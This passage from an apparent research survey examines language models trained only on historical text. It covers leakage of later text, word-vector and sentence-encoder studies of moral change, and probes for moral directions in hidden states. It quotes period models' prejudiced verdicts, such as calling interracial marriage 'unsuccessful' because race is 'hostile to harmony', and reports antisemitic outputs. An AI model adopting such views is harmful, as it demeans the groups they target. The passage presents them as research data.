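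### How later text gets in

Later text can leak into the training data when a volume is catalogued under the wrong date. Luo and colleagues selected Harvard's books by the main date in each catalogue record. This is the year of printing for a book, but it can be the year the series began for a journal or a series of reports, so a filter set at 1913 also accepts later volumes. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, but one of its later volumes described the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, and TypewriterLM could name that year. An earlier version of the model could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the training text included recent volumes of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

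The first attempt at Lüshi-1840 went wrong because the developer dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. The program assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557, because his surname is also the dynasty's name. The resulting collection mostly stopped at 1644 but had twentieth-century material scattered through it. When the developer gave the model the names of the imperial reigns up to the one current in 1840, it added the name of the next reign, which began after 1840.

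Developers can reduce such errors by treating recorded dates with caution. A Ranke-4B developer wrote in a forum exchange (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025) that the team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest year when several are possible. Kocur checked the archive records of nearly 4,000 Polish documents and found 13 scans from lending collections of modern editions, none of which the date field had flagged.

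A correctly dated work can still contain later additions. An editor may have written an introduction or footnotes a century later, and libraries and scanning companies add their own notices. TimeCapsuleLLM, for example, sometimes produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". In the cleaned collection for Lüshi-1840, one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Translations cause a similar problem. Kocur found eleven volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s, filed under an earlier literary period. For a moral test, an introduction may do more harm than a library notice, because a modern editor introducing a planter's memoir might well condemn slavery.

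The third source of leakage is post-training, in which developers turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions. Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate Talkie's answers, and trained Talkie towards the answers it rated higher. The average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They next trained Talkie on selected conversations with another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After post-training, a smaller version answered in the bulleted style of web articles, and the model rating the answers could pass on modern moral preferences in the same way.

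Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by requiring nearly every word of each sample answer to appear in a source passage from before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and modern models helped choose which examples to keep. A probe needs only hidden states and doesn't need the model to hold a conversation, so a researcher can avoid the problem by using the base model, the version before post-training.

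### How developers measure leakage

One method checks how surprising a model finds later events. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 one-line descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025 and scored each in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

A byte is roughly one letter of English. If a model gives a ten-letter phrase a probability of 1 in 1,024, the phrase takes ten bits to encode and scores 1 bit per byte. A less probable phrase of the same length scores higher.

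TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.60 on later ones. Talkie averaged 1.14 and 1.61. Llama 3.1, a modern comparison model, scored fairly evenly across the same three centuries. These results are good evidence that most of the training text predates the cutoffs, but averages can't rule out a small amount of later text. If only 0.1 per cent of Talkie's training tokens came from after 1930, that would still be 260 million tokens, or about 2,600 books of 100,000 tokens each.

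Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about individual events. They counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and added information that was not in the question. They also used a looser standard that required only the added information.

| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, loose | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
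| TypewriterLM, trained on 287,860 sample answers | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie, conversational | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM correctly dated no events after its cutoff, but this means little because it correctly dated no events before its cutoff either. Talkie's score of zero is also misleading. When Levine and colleagues asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his New Deal laws. It also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. In an earlier run of Luo and colleagues' own test, Talkie dated the start of the New Deal to 1933.

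These examples matter for the two reversals that seemed to suit Talkie, because the text from which it learned about Roosevelt and the war could also have included the later views of Prohibition and eugenics.

The tests on Lüshi-1840 also missed later text in its training data. Its developer found that events after 1840 were about 38 per cent more surprising to the model than events up to 1820, relative to a modern model. But a search of the training text with new markers found at least four whole books from after 1840.

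No one has a good measure of moral leakage. Luo and colleagues warn that their model may have absorbed social values from after 1913, which would be hard to detect. Leakage could make a model favour later moral views, but the main test looks for the same result as evidence of moral foresight, so treating every such answer as leakage would rule out foresight in advance. Searching the training text for post-cutoff documents on the subject of a test item gives better evidence.

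### Why a modern model is not a substitute

Making a capable modern model behave like an old one would be much easier than training one on dated text, and Underwood and colleagues tried two ways of doing it. They first asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914. They then used another program to estimate when each continuation was written, and compared those dates with the estimates for real passages, using a measure that is zero when the two sets of dates match. GPT-4o scored 0.310 after seeing one example and 0.350 after twenty, so more examples did not help. GPT-1914, their own small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006.

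They also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on selected examples. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, scored 0.002 after training on about two thousand period passages and their continuations, slightly better than GPT-1914. Fine-tuning was less successful at convincing expert readers. Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned the model again on answers about subjects that people understood differently in 1914, then showed the experts four answers to each question and asked which came from a real period source. The experts picked the real answer 56 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent. If the two had been indistinguishable, the experts would have chosen them about equally often.

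Newer models may well imitate the past better than these did, but this test concerns the model's hidden states, so better imitation would not be enough. Göttlich and colleagues argue that no prompt can fully remove what a model has learned about later events.

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the project that used Early English Books Online, released 18 "historical" models, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The larger ones have 70 billion parameters, more than five times as many as Talkie. None is a period-trained model, because Qiu and colleagues began with Llama 3, a modern model in two sizes, and continued its training on text from each century. All 18 therefore started with weights (parameter values) learned from modern text. If slavery scored as bad along a goodness direction in the eighteenth-century version, that result could be left over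 from Llama 3. Comparing that version with the original Llama 3 would still be useful, since any difference would show how far a century's text can move a direction that a model has already learned.

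## Moral associations in word and sentence vectors from dated text

Before anyone had trained a capable language model on historical text, researchers ran simpler versions of the test on word and sentence vectors calculated from dated text. The two closest studies are from around 2020. One tracked single words, including "slavery", from the 1800s onwards. The other scored short phrases using vectors trained on books from as early as 1510.

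### Virtue and vice, decade by decade

A word vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that a program calculates for a word from the words that tend to appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vector for "sugar" should be closer to the vector for "molasses" than to the one for "parliament".

A word has the same vector in every sentence, whereas a language model's hidden state for that word depends on the words before it. Word vectors can still stand in for a period-trained model, because researchers can calculate a set from the text of a single decade. Each set has its own orientation, so researchers usually rotate the sets into alignment before comparing decades.

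Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used a separate set of word vectors for each decade from 1800. They took seed words for virtues and vices from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list that psychologists compiled for studying moral language. They averaged the vectors of the virtue words and of the vice words separately, then assigned each query word to the class with the nearer average.

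This rule sorts words exactly as the difference of means does when the dividing point is halfway between the two averages. In the earlier two-number example, "holding a man as a slave" was 3 units from the good average and 4 from the bad one, so it falls on the good side by either method. The distances also give a score between 0 and 1:

p(virtue) = e^(−distance to virtue) ÷ (e^(−distance to virtue) + e^(−distance to vice))

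For distances of 3 and 4, the score is about 0.73. A word equally far from both averages scores 0.5.

When Xie and colleagues tried the method on the seed words, it put 90 per cent of them in the right class, and 89 per cent on average across all the decades. Old text therefore contains a usable contrast between words for virtue and words for vice. The scores also had a correlation of 0.43 with people's ratings of how pleasant words are. Xie and colleagues used this as a check on the method, but it also bears on the valence reading. Pleasantness accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in the scores, so the two overlap but are not the same.

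"Slavery" lay near the border between virtue and vice in the 1800s and then moved towards vice. The trend had a slope of −0.00013, apparently per year, and was significant at the 5 per cent level. Over two centuries, that slope would lower the probability of virtue by 2.6 percentage points. A word that began equally far from the virtue and vice averages and ended a tenth of a unit nearer to vice would fall from 0.5 to 0.475, about as much as the whole trend. Xie and colleagues also measured each word's moral relevance by comparing it with neutral words, and found no significant trend in the moral relevance of "slavery".

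"Democracy" moved towards virtue over the same period. "Gay" is harder to interpret because it once meant cheerful and later came to mean homosexual. A change in its score could come from this change of meaning rather than from a change in moral opinion.

The direction of the slavery trend fits the history, and under the approval reading, a topic on which writers were divided should start near the border, as slavery does. But the trend doesn't test a reversed item, because the series begins more than a decade after the British campaign against the slave trade took off, and even its first decade includes plenty of condemnation. The Southern writers who called slavery a positive good came later, but the single vector for each decade mixes their usage with everyone else's.

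### Present-day seed words

Six researchers compiled the Moral Foundations Dictionary without considering what a reader in 1820 would have called a virtue. *Twentieth century morality*, a study of moral words in books from 1900 to 2007, explains that they listed associations, synonyms and antonyms for five areas of morality: harm, fairness, loyalty to a group, authority and purity. They then deleted words that were only distantly related or had a mainly non-moral meaning.

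A list made in this way can build the later view into the direction. If the list includes words for prejudice among the vices, a practice that writers of 1820 often mentioned alongside prejudice would score as a vice, even if most of those writers saw little wrong with prejudice. The bias could also work against reform, because the dictionary counts "duty" as a virtue and "overthrowing" as a vice, and defenders of slavery often wrote about order and the danger of revolt.

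Words also change their meaning. Two centuries ago, "discrimination" meant telling things apart, and now it usually means treating people unjustly. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2024) criticises earlier studies, including Xie and colleagues', for assuming that moral words had kept their meanings. Ramezani and colleagues scored the words in a newer version of the dictionary for moral relevance in each decade. From the 1800s to the 1990s, 396 words gained markedly in relevance and 290 stayed stable. The stable words started out more relevant than those that gained.

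Ramezani and colleagues' own method has a related weakness. They calculated the average for moral words from 1990s vectors and used it for every earlier decade, which they say follows Xie and colleagues. The resulting scores measure how close an old usage was to the moral language of the 1990s. To find a period's own goodness direction, a researcher would have to recalculate the averages from that period's text.

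One apparent remedy is to use only words whose associations have stayed the same. Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, picked a small set of words with strong and stable positive or negative associations over 150 years, and checked them in the *Oxford English Dictionary*. They used these words to estimate how positive or negative thousands of others had been. Between 1850–1880 and 1970–2000, more than 5 per cent of the non-neutral words switched from positive to negative or the reverse. "Pathetic", for instance, was once closer to "passionate" and later came to suggest weakness.

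However, a small set of stable words did worse than a larger set in a direct comparison. Hellrich, Buechel and Hahn (2018), in *Modeling Word Emotion in Historical Language*, asked two doctoral students who were used to reading nineteenth-century texts to rate 100 common English words as a person of the 1830s would have felt about them. The researchers tried to predict those ratings from vectors based on American text of the 1830s, using as seeds either 19 of Hamilton and colleagues' stable words or about 1,000 words with modern ratings. The larger set gave better predictions in all six comparisons, although only one difference was statistically significant. The best correlation, averaged over three kinds of emotional rating, was only about 0.36.

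The number of items seems to matter as well as the stability of their meanings, so a researcher looking for a goodness direction would want many stable items rather than a few very stable ones. Phrases should help, because a phrase like "robbing a traveller" is less likely to change meaning than a single word.

The ratings suggest how much feelings about ordinary words may have changed. The students' pleasantness ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with modern ones. The students gave "daughter" 3.5 on a nine-point scale, while modern raters gave it 6.7, and in interviews afterwards they attributed the difference partly to feminism's influence. But the ratings are two present-day students' guesses about the 1830s, and may reflect what they had learned about the period as much as how people then felt.

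### What one word leaves out

A vector for "slavery" summarises every use of the word, including "slavery to sin" and complaints about taxes. It also gives an abolitionist's sentence the same weight as a planter's. Abolitionists had more reason to use the word often, so the vector could move towards vice because they were writing more, even if no other writer had changed their views.

Defenders of slavery often described it in other words. Park and Cordell (2025), in *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language*, compared "slave" and "servant", both of which could refer to enslaved people, in seven American newspapers from 1850 to 1865, three antislavery and four Southern. "Slave" tended to appear with legal, economic and administrative terms. In the Southern papers, "servant" appeared with words for home and family, which suited the claim that enslaved people belonged to a contented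 household. A researcher who follows only "slave" or "slavery" will therefore miss much of the language that expressed approval of slavery.

Park and Cordell also removed repeated passages, because a newspaper might run the same advertisement for months. Otherwise, one repeated notice about the price of a servant's travel could have shaped the vector for "servant".

Writers on the same side could also use a word differently. Soni, Klein and Eisenstein (2021), in *Abolitionist Networks*, calculated word vectors that could vary between ten newspapers, most of them abolitionist, from 1827 to 1865. They identified hundreds of changes in word meaning and worked out which papers adopted each one first. Two papers edited by women, *The Provincial Freeman* and *The Lily*, adopted many of the changes before the others. Soni and colleagues illustrate why such changes matter with the word "freedom",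 which white abolitionists at first understood mainly as legal emancipation, while Black Americans also used it to mean social, economic and educational justice.

Separate vectors for each publication would improve on the slavery result, because a researcher could then test whether "slavery" moved towards vice within the Southern press or only across all publications combined. *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (2021) takes a complementary approach and tries to identify automatically which texts account for a moral change.

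### Scoring phrases with a sentence encoder

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, moved from words to phrases. They used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns a whole sentence into a list of 512 numbers. To score "murder people", they encoded the question "Should I murder people?" and two opposite answers, then calculated:

score = similarity(question, "Yes, I should") − similarity(question, "No, I should not")

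The similarity is the cosine, the dot product of the two vectors after scaling each to length 1. A positive score means the question lies closer to "yes". They repeated this with ten question forms, such as "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it good behaviour to …?", and averaged the results.

The method can distinguish "kill time" from "kill people", which a vector for "kill" alone cannot. To study different periods, Schramowski and colleagues retrained the encoder separately on several collections. The British Library's digitised books supplied about 1.4 million sentences from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 3.4 million from the eighteenth and 231 million from the nineteenth. Three collections of Reuters news covered 1987, 1996–97 and 2008–09. Another collection combined religious books with the constitutions of 193 countries.

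The table gives the rank of some actions in each collection. A rank of 1 is the most acceptable, and the least acceptable ranks are in the 120s. An asterisk means the verb and its object never appear together within two consecutive sentences of that collection.

| Action | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700–1799 | Books 1800–1899 | News 1987 | News 1996–97 | News 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
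| Steal money | 103 | 104 | 112 | 102 | 122 | 101 |
| Kill people | 75 | 98 | 122 | 107 | 123 | 84 |
| Divorce my wife | 47 | 28 | 123 | 123* | 115 | 125 |
| Become a good parent | 26 | 75 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Go to church | 110 | 73 | 57 | 94* | 19 | 27 |
| Be moral | 19 | 32 | 113 | 27 | 68 | 53 |

"Steal money" stayed near the bottom of the ranking throughout. Within the nineteenth century, the order of phrases such as "marry a rich man" and "marry a woman" also stayed the same from decade to decade, although their scores changed. In the news collections, going to work and to school became more acceptable, and eating meat became less acceptable. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints" of moral choices and that researchers can track these imprints over time.

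The results from older texts do not support the word "accurate". In the books of 1510 to 1699, killing people ranked above going to church, at a time when English law mostly required people to attend. "Torture my friend" was among the five most acceptable actions. In nineteenth-century books, "smile to a murderer" was in the top five and "be moral" was close to the bottom. Killing people ranked around the middle in the oldest books (75th) and in the religious texts and constitutions (67th), although Schramowski and colleagues write that every collection treats it as extremely negative.

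A more basic problem, which the encoder shares with the ProgressGym models, is that it had already learned from modern text before it processed any old books. In its case, that text was web forums, question-and-answer pages, news and Wikipedia. With the 1987 news collection, for example, "divorce my wife" came out as one of the five worst actions, even though the verb "divorce" does not occur in the collection. Journalists' use of the verb in 1987 therefore cannot explain the result.

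Qiu and colleagues also used a modern sentence encoder to measure how prominent several themes were in texts from each century. Religion was most prominent in the sixteenth century, during the Reformation, and declined sharply after the seventeenth. Using a modern encoder is probably less of a problem for measuring themes than for measuring moral associations, because it can detect that a sermon is about religion even if its moral associations differ from the writer's.

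The Moral Choice Machine also responded to pleasant words. Using the original encoder, Schramowski and colleagues scored "harm people" at −0.058. The score rose to +0.019 when they changed the phrase to "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people", although harming such people is no better. Phrases that defenders of slavery used, such as "a kind master", would probably have a similar effect on the score for "holding a man as a slave".

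### What carries over to a period direction

The decade vectors are the stronger evidence that a period-trained model would have a goodness direction, because one set of seed words separated well in vectors from old text. They also give some reason to expect the direction to follow usage, since the position of "slavery" moved as writing about slavery changed. But the movement was very small, and a change in who was writing could have caused it whichever of the three readings is correct.

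*The Moral Choice Machine* adds less, because its results reflect both old books and modern training, and its rankings include no item about slavery or women's votes. In 2022 Schramowski and others went on to look for a moral direction in a modern language model. None of the later studies of dated text combines phrases, seeds drawn from the period and a model never trained on modern writing. A language model trained only on text from the period meets the last condition and can also answer questions, so researchers have begun to ask such models directly for moral verdicts, as in *Time Machine Experiments*.

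## What period-trained models answer when asked for a moral verdict

The most detailed record of a period-trained model's moral answers comes from *Time Machine Experiments*, a study by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues. It measured whether 240 participants in Britain and the United States changed their beliefs about the morals of the past after an exchange with Talkie or with GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released in 2026. Participants also had to guess the moral verdicts of the model they were given, so the researchers first collected both models' verdicts on the same twelve subjects.

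### From a poll question to an unfinished sentence

Yakura and colleagues started with about 420 survey questions, mostly from Gallup polls first run between 1935 and 1969. They added 44 from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions date from 1972 onwards. For these, they chose the question in each subject category on which opinion had changed most.

They then dropped or reworded any question that a model with a 1930 cutoff could not answer. They reworded a 1954 question about that year's Supreme Court decision to ask about teaching children of different races in the same schools, though the question did not reach the final set. They also rejected questions of fact, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, because a change in the answers would reflect medical knowledge rather than morals. They kept words like "wrong" out of the prompt so that the model had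 to supply the verdict.

Forty-one questions remained, and the researchers used twelve of them, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey. They covered married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, physical punishment of children, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, premarital sex, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for buying guns, and employing an openly homosexual teacher.

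Each question became an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. In 1936, for example, Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The new version began "A married woman taking a paying job", kept the detail about the husband, and ended with "is".

Small changes in wording affected the answers. Talkie treated "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as a sentence about childbirth until the researchers added the word "deliberately". When a sentence began with the amount a government spends on something, the model supplied a size, such as "large", instead of a judgment.

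### Drawing the verdicts

The researchers wanted a reason as well as a verdict, but when they continued the sentence with "because", Talkie repeated its verdict as the reason. So they first prompted it for a one-word judgment, then gave it a second prompt with that word in the sentence, followed by "The reason is that".

Because the same prompt can produce different answers, Yakura and colleagues drew 25 answers per item, with the program picking each word at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. They also drew one "greedy" answer, for which the program always picked the most probable word. The reasons almost never repeated, so the researchers identified the side the verdicts took most often. On euthanasia and the physical punishment of children, the verdicts fell on both sides often enough that the researchers classed those items as two-sided.

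In 94 of its 300 draws, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side. The researchers then restricted its first answer to one of two sides, which they did not do with Talkie.

### Ten disagreements out of twelve

After this adjustment, the two models gave opposite verdicts on ten of the twelve items. Talkie answered that the death penalty for murder was "justifiable" because the crime is "so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished". It also answered that striking or spanking a child who misbehaves was "justifiable" because "it prevents him from doing worse", and that marriage between a man and a woman of different races was "unsuccessful" because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

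The researchers picked these reference answers by hand, partly for how easily a present-day participant could guess them, so they are clearer than randomly chosen ones would be. "Unsuccessful" is also an odd moral verdict because it is a prediction about how a marriage will turn out, and a writer could think such marriages likely to fail without thinking them wrong.

The count of ten shows that Talkie's answers differ considerably from a modern model's on contested subjects, but it can't be used to estimate how often the two would disagree about morals in general, because the researchers looked for contested subjects and, in the later survey, for questions on which opinion had changed greatly. The cutoff alone cannot explain the difference, since GPT-5.5 also differs from Talkie in size, training method and style, and the researchers forced GPT-5.5 to choose. They suggest comparing Talkie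 with its modern twin, which is a closer match.

Talkie's majority verdict matched the oldest available poll on five of the eight Gallup items, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear. Coin tosses would match at least five of the eight polls about 36 per cent of the time. The abortion item can be set aside because the 1962 poll asked about a specific case, while the unfinished sentence was general. That leaves five matches out of seven, and coin tosses would do at least as well about 23 per cent of the time.

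All these polls also came after Talkie's cutoff, some by decades. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat the matches as evidence about the model's "voice", not as a test against public opinion in the period of its training text. A mismatch could also mean that writers and the public disagreed, so it doesn't necessarily count against the approval reading.

*Time Machine Experiments* is also unclear about which version of Talkie gave the verdicts. Its appendix describes the model in one place as having no instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and in another as instruction-tuned. If the researchers used the instruction-tuned version, its post-training could have influenced the verdicts.

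In free conversations with Talkie, many participants asked about women, race and homosexuality, and they often pointed out that the model endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups by another standard. This suggests that, at least in what it wrote, Talkie did not extend its general principles to those groups, as the goodness reading would allow. One researcher read all the transcripts and grouped them by topic, but nobody scored them systematically.

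### Prejudice in other models' outputs

Developers of other period-trained models also report that their models reflect the morals of the training text. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their period, including antisemitic statements. *Mr. Chatterbox (Beta)*, the page where visitors can talk to the Victorian model, describes the model's ideas and worldview as drawn from nineteenth-century literature. Levine and colleagues warn that Talkie reflects the "culture and values" of its texts and can produce offensive outputs.

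In a report on a workshop they organised in Zurich, Göttlich and colleagues go further, writing that models trained only on text from before a cutoff "more reliably reproduce period-specific beliefs, uncertainties, and normative judgments". They give no figures for this claim and don't say which judgments they checked or how.

Prejudice in old print also appears outside arguments about race. When Underwood and colleagues selected 250 passages from books published from 1905 to 1914, they noticed that descriptions of places outside Europe tended to turn into generalisations about race. A model trained on such books could therefore produce a racial judgment in answer to a question about travel.

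Given these reports, period-trained models will probably often answer as their sources would have. The reports do not show how often, because developers warning readers about offensive outputs have no need to count the inoffensive ones. No published study appears to have tested a period-trained model on a systematic set of moral questions about slavery, women's suffrage or race. Of the twelve items above, those on interracial marriage and women in high political office come closest to such questions.

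The same procedure could fill part of this gap with little effort. For example, a researcher could give TypewriterLM an unfinished sentence about a woman voting for a member of Parliament and count the verdicts in its completions.

### Models as stand-ins for past populations

Some researchers hope to use such answers to learn what people in the past thought. *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (Varnum, Baumard and colleagues, 2024) proposes using models trained on historical text as "populations of simulated historical participants". Psychologists can't survey people from the past, but a historical model could answer in their place. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* quotes some of the proposed uses, such as comparing how Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese would cooperate in economic games, or exploring attitudes to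 gender roles in medieval Europe.

Training a model on text from the Vikings' own time could be difficult, since most of the sagas about them date from centuries later. Even in periods with plenty of print, the writers were not a fair sample of the population. In an interview with Scientific American, Varnum suggested correcting for this by fine-tuning the models a little or weighting their answers, and comparing the results with other historical evidence, but said it would be a real challenge.

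*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* makes the more basic objection that these systems model the surviving archive, which literacy, genre and preservation have shaped, rather than past minds or populations. The paper proposes a "validity ladder" that separates claims about texts, about discourse and about populations. Yakura and colleagues take a similar view of their own results and call Talkie "a generative extension of what was written and preserved".

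Talkie's answer on interracial marriage is reasonable evidence that its training text contained similar arguments. It is weaker evidence of how commonly writers made them, and weaker still of what most people in 1930 believed.

This objection matters less for the test of a goodness direction than for simulated surveys. The approval reading is only about the training text, so weighting the answers to represent people who left no writing would be a mistake in that test.

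### Why an answer is not a probe result

A model's answer comes from its output probabilities, while a goodness direction lies in its hidden states, so the answer may or may not match the verdict read from that direction.

A text predictor has to continue in the voice of whoever seems to be writing. In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift's narrator calmly recommends that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. A model that predicts the essay well must give high probability to the narrator's words of approval. It would probably predict the rest of the essay better if its hidden states also reflected that Swift found the plan monstrous. The model's next sentence would show only approval, but a probe of its hidden states might also detect Swift's condemnation.

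The voice also depends on the prompt. The same model could finish "Holding a man as a slave is" with "a sin" below the title of an abolitionist newspaper, and with something much more favorable to slavery below the title of a Charleston one. Drawing 25 answers is more informative than drawing one because it shows how often each kind of voice appears. But when the verdicts are split, as Talkie's were on euthanasia, the answers can't show whether the model's hidden states place the act on the good side or the bad. Hidden states also change with the preceding words, so a probe doesn't completely avoid the prompt's influence.

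Post-training is another reason for caution. Luo and colleagues argue that modern habits remain in the wording of the sample answers used in this stage, even if researchers remove modern facts or ask a modern model to write in an old style. Post-training can also change the answers a model gives more than it changes what the model has learned. GPT-5.5's tendency to avoid taking sides is probably an example, since it readily gave a verdict once the researchers limited its options.

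Older models trained on modern text could describe a group favorably when asked directly and still associate negative traits with its dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared what models wrote about African Americans when asked openly with the traits they associated with speakers of African American English. The open answers were more positive overall than the stereotypes recorded in studies of people, but the associations with the dialect were more negative than any that experiments had recorded from people, even in the 1930s. Both measures came from the models' outputs, not from probes of their internal activations.

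A researcher can compare the probabilities a base model assigns to "right" and "wrong" at the end of a sentence. Yakura and colleagues used base Talkie's probabilities to measure how well participants' endings fitted the model's language. As a check, they attached endings to the wrong openings, and the model then assigned each word or piece of a word in the endings, on average, less than half the probability it did with the correct openings. The base model's probabilities therefore depend on whether a verdict suits its subject, though they are still predictions of what a writer would put next.

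Answers do have one advantage over probes: they reveal misunderstandings. The researchers read Talkie's answers and discovered that it had confused ending a pregnancy with childbirth. A probe would have given the same phrase a score, probably on the good side, without revealing the mistake. It therefore makes sense to read a model's answers to each test item before trusting the item's score.

Talkie could complete the sentence about interracial marriage with a disapproving word in every sample while its hidden states placed such a marriage on the good side of the moral direction, or the reverse. The only way to find out is to measure the hidden states.

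## What probes have found in present-day models

Researchers have looked for moral directions in the hidden states of present-day models since 2021. All of these models learned from modern text, and as of December 2026 no known study has fitted a moral probe to a period-trained model. The modern results still matter for the test because they show what a direction fitted to good and bad acts responds to.

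### The first moral direction

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions such as "Should I lie?" and recorded the numbers BERT produced for each. From these they calculated one direction, then scored new phrases by their position along it. They also asked 29 students and 234 online participants similar yes-or-no questions. BERT's scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online participants' answers at 0.79.

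The table shows some of the results on a scale from −1 (wrong) to 1 (right).

| Action | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The moral direction scored eating meat as wrong, although about nine in ten of the online participants accepted it. When Schramowski and colleagues had BERT fill in what kind of behaviour eating meat is, its most likely words included "dangerous" and "prohibited". Associations like these, rather than moral foresight, could explain the low score. A period-trained model's score for slavery will need to be checked for similar associations.

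### Directions that need fewer moral labels

Methods that need fewer labels leave researchers less room to build their own views into the direction. Schramowski and colleagues used the main axis of variation, also known as the first principal component. It is the direction w, of length 1, that makes

variance of (h · w)

as large as possible. In other words, it is the line along which the hidden states spread out most, and the calculation uses no labels.

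The invented example in the first section had four labelled phrases, at (4, 3), (2, 5), (0, 2) and (−2, 0). Their main axis points along (4, 3), exactly as the difference of means did, and accounts for 88 per cent of the variation. This works because the four phrases differ mainly in how good they are. If the researcher adds two phrases that differ mainly in writing style, at (1, 12) and (1, −7), the axis turns to follow the second number almost entirely and mostly measures style.

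The choice of phrases therefore supplies much of the information that labels would have provided. Schramowski and colleagues chose verbs from sets that earlier research had found to be positive, neutral or negative, and the main axis accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation. With random verbs, it accounted for about 15 per cent on average, and its scores correlated at best moderately with people's answers. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested a version of the method on about 32 sentence pairs at a time. The main axis accounted for only 8 to 11 per cent of the variation and classified sentences poorly.

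Another approach looks for answers that are consistent with one another. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which was meant to find what a model treats as true. A researcher writes each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records both hidden states. A probe turns them into two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is. Training then minimises

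(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the total unchanged, so a researcher still needs some labelled examples to know which end of the direction means "true". A deeper problem is that many properties other than truth also take opposite values for opposite statements. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the words "Yes" and "No", and relies on the next most prominent difference being the knowledge the researcher wants. With moral questions, that difference could just as well be what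 most writers would say. A slaveholder's opinions can be as consistent as an abolitionist's, so consistency alone can't separate the approval reading from the goodness reading.

The most recent moral results of this kind come from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026). Its method uses the model's output probabilities, so it isn't a probe. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other and in which the model can predict each label from the others. The search starts with a few random labels and mostly keeps changes that improve the set.

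Alizadeh and colleagues tried this on four base models and 2,024 everyday moral claims, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. The labels matched people's judgments at least 81 per cent of the time in every model. On another benchmark, one model's accuracy rose from 67 to 96 per cent on common-sense morality, but only from 49 to 60 per cent on judging which of two outcomes was more pleasant.

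They also tested 8,094 statements assigning human rights to different groups. The base models made errors on 12 per cent of them when asked directly, and the search reduced this to 4 per cent. All the models made fewer errors when a statement said that a group "should have" a right rather than that it has one. This difference would matter more in a period-trained model, since "women have the right to vote" was false under British law in 1875, whether or not a writer thought women should vote.

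These results show that a base model can sort moral claims with very little help. But as with Cho and colleagues' human ratings, agreement with present-day judgments doesn't show whether the model is sorting by goodness or by present-day approval. Running the search on a period-trained model could help show which moral view its training text makes most coherent.

### One mechanism for many kinds of verdict

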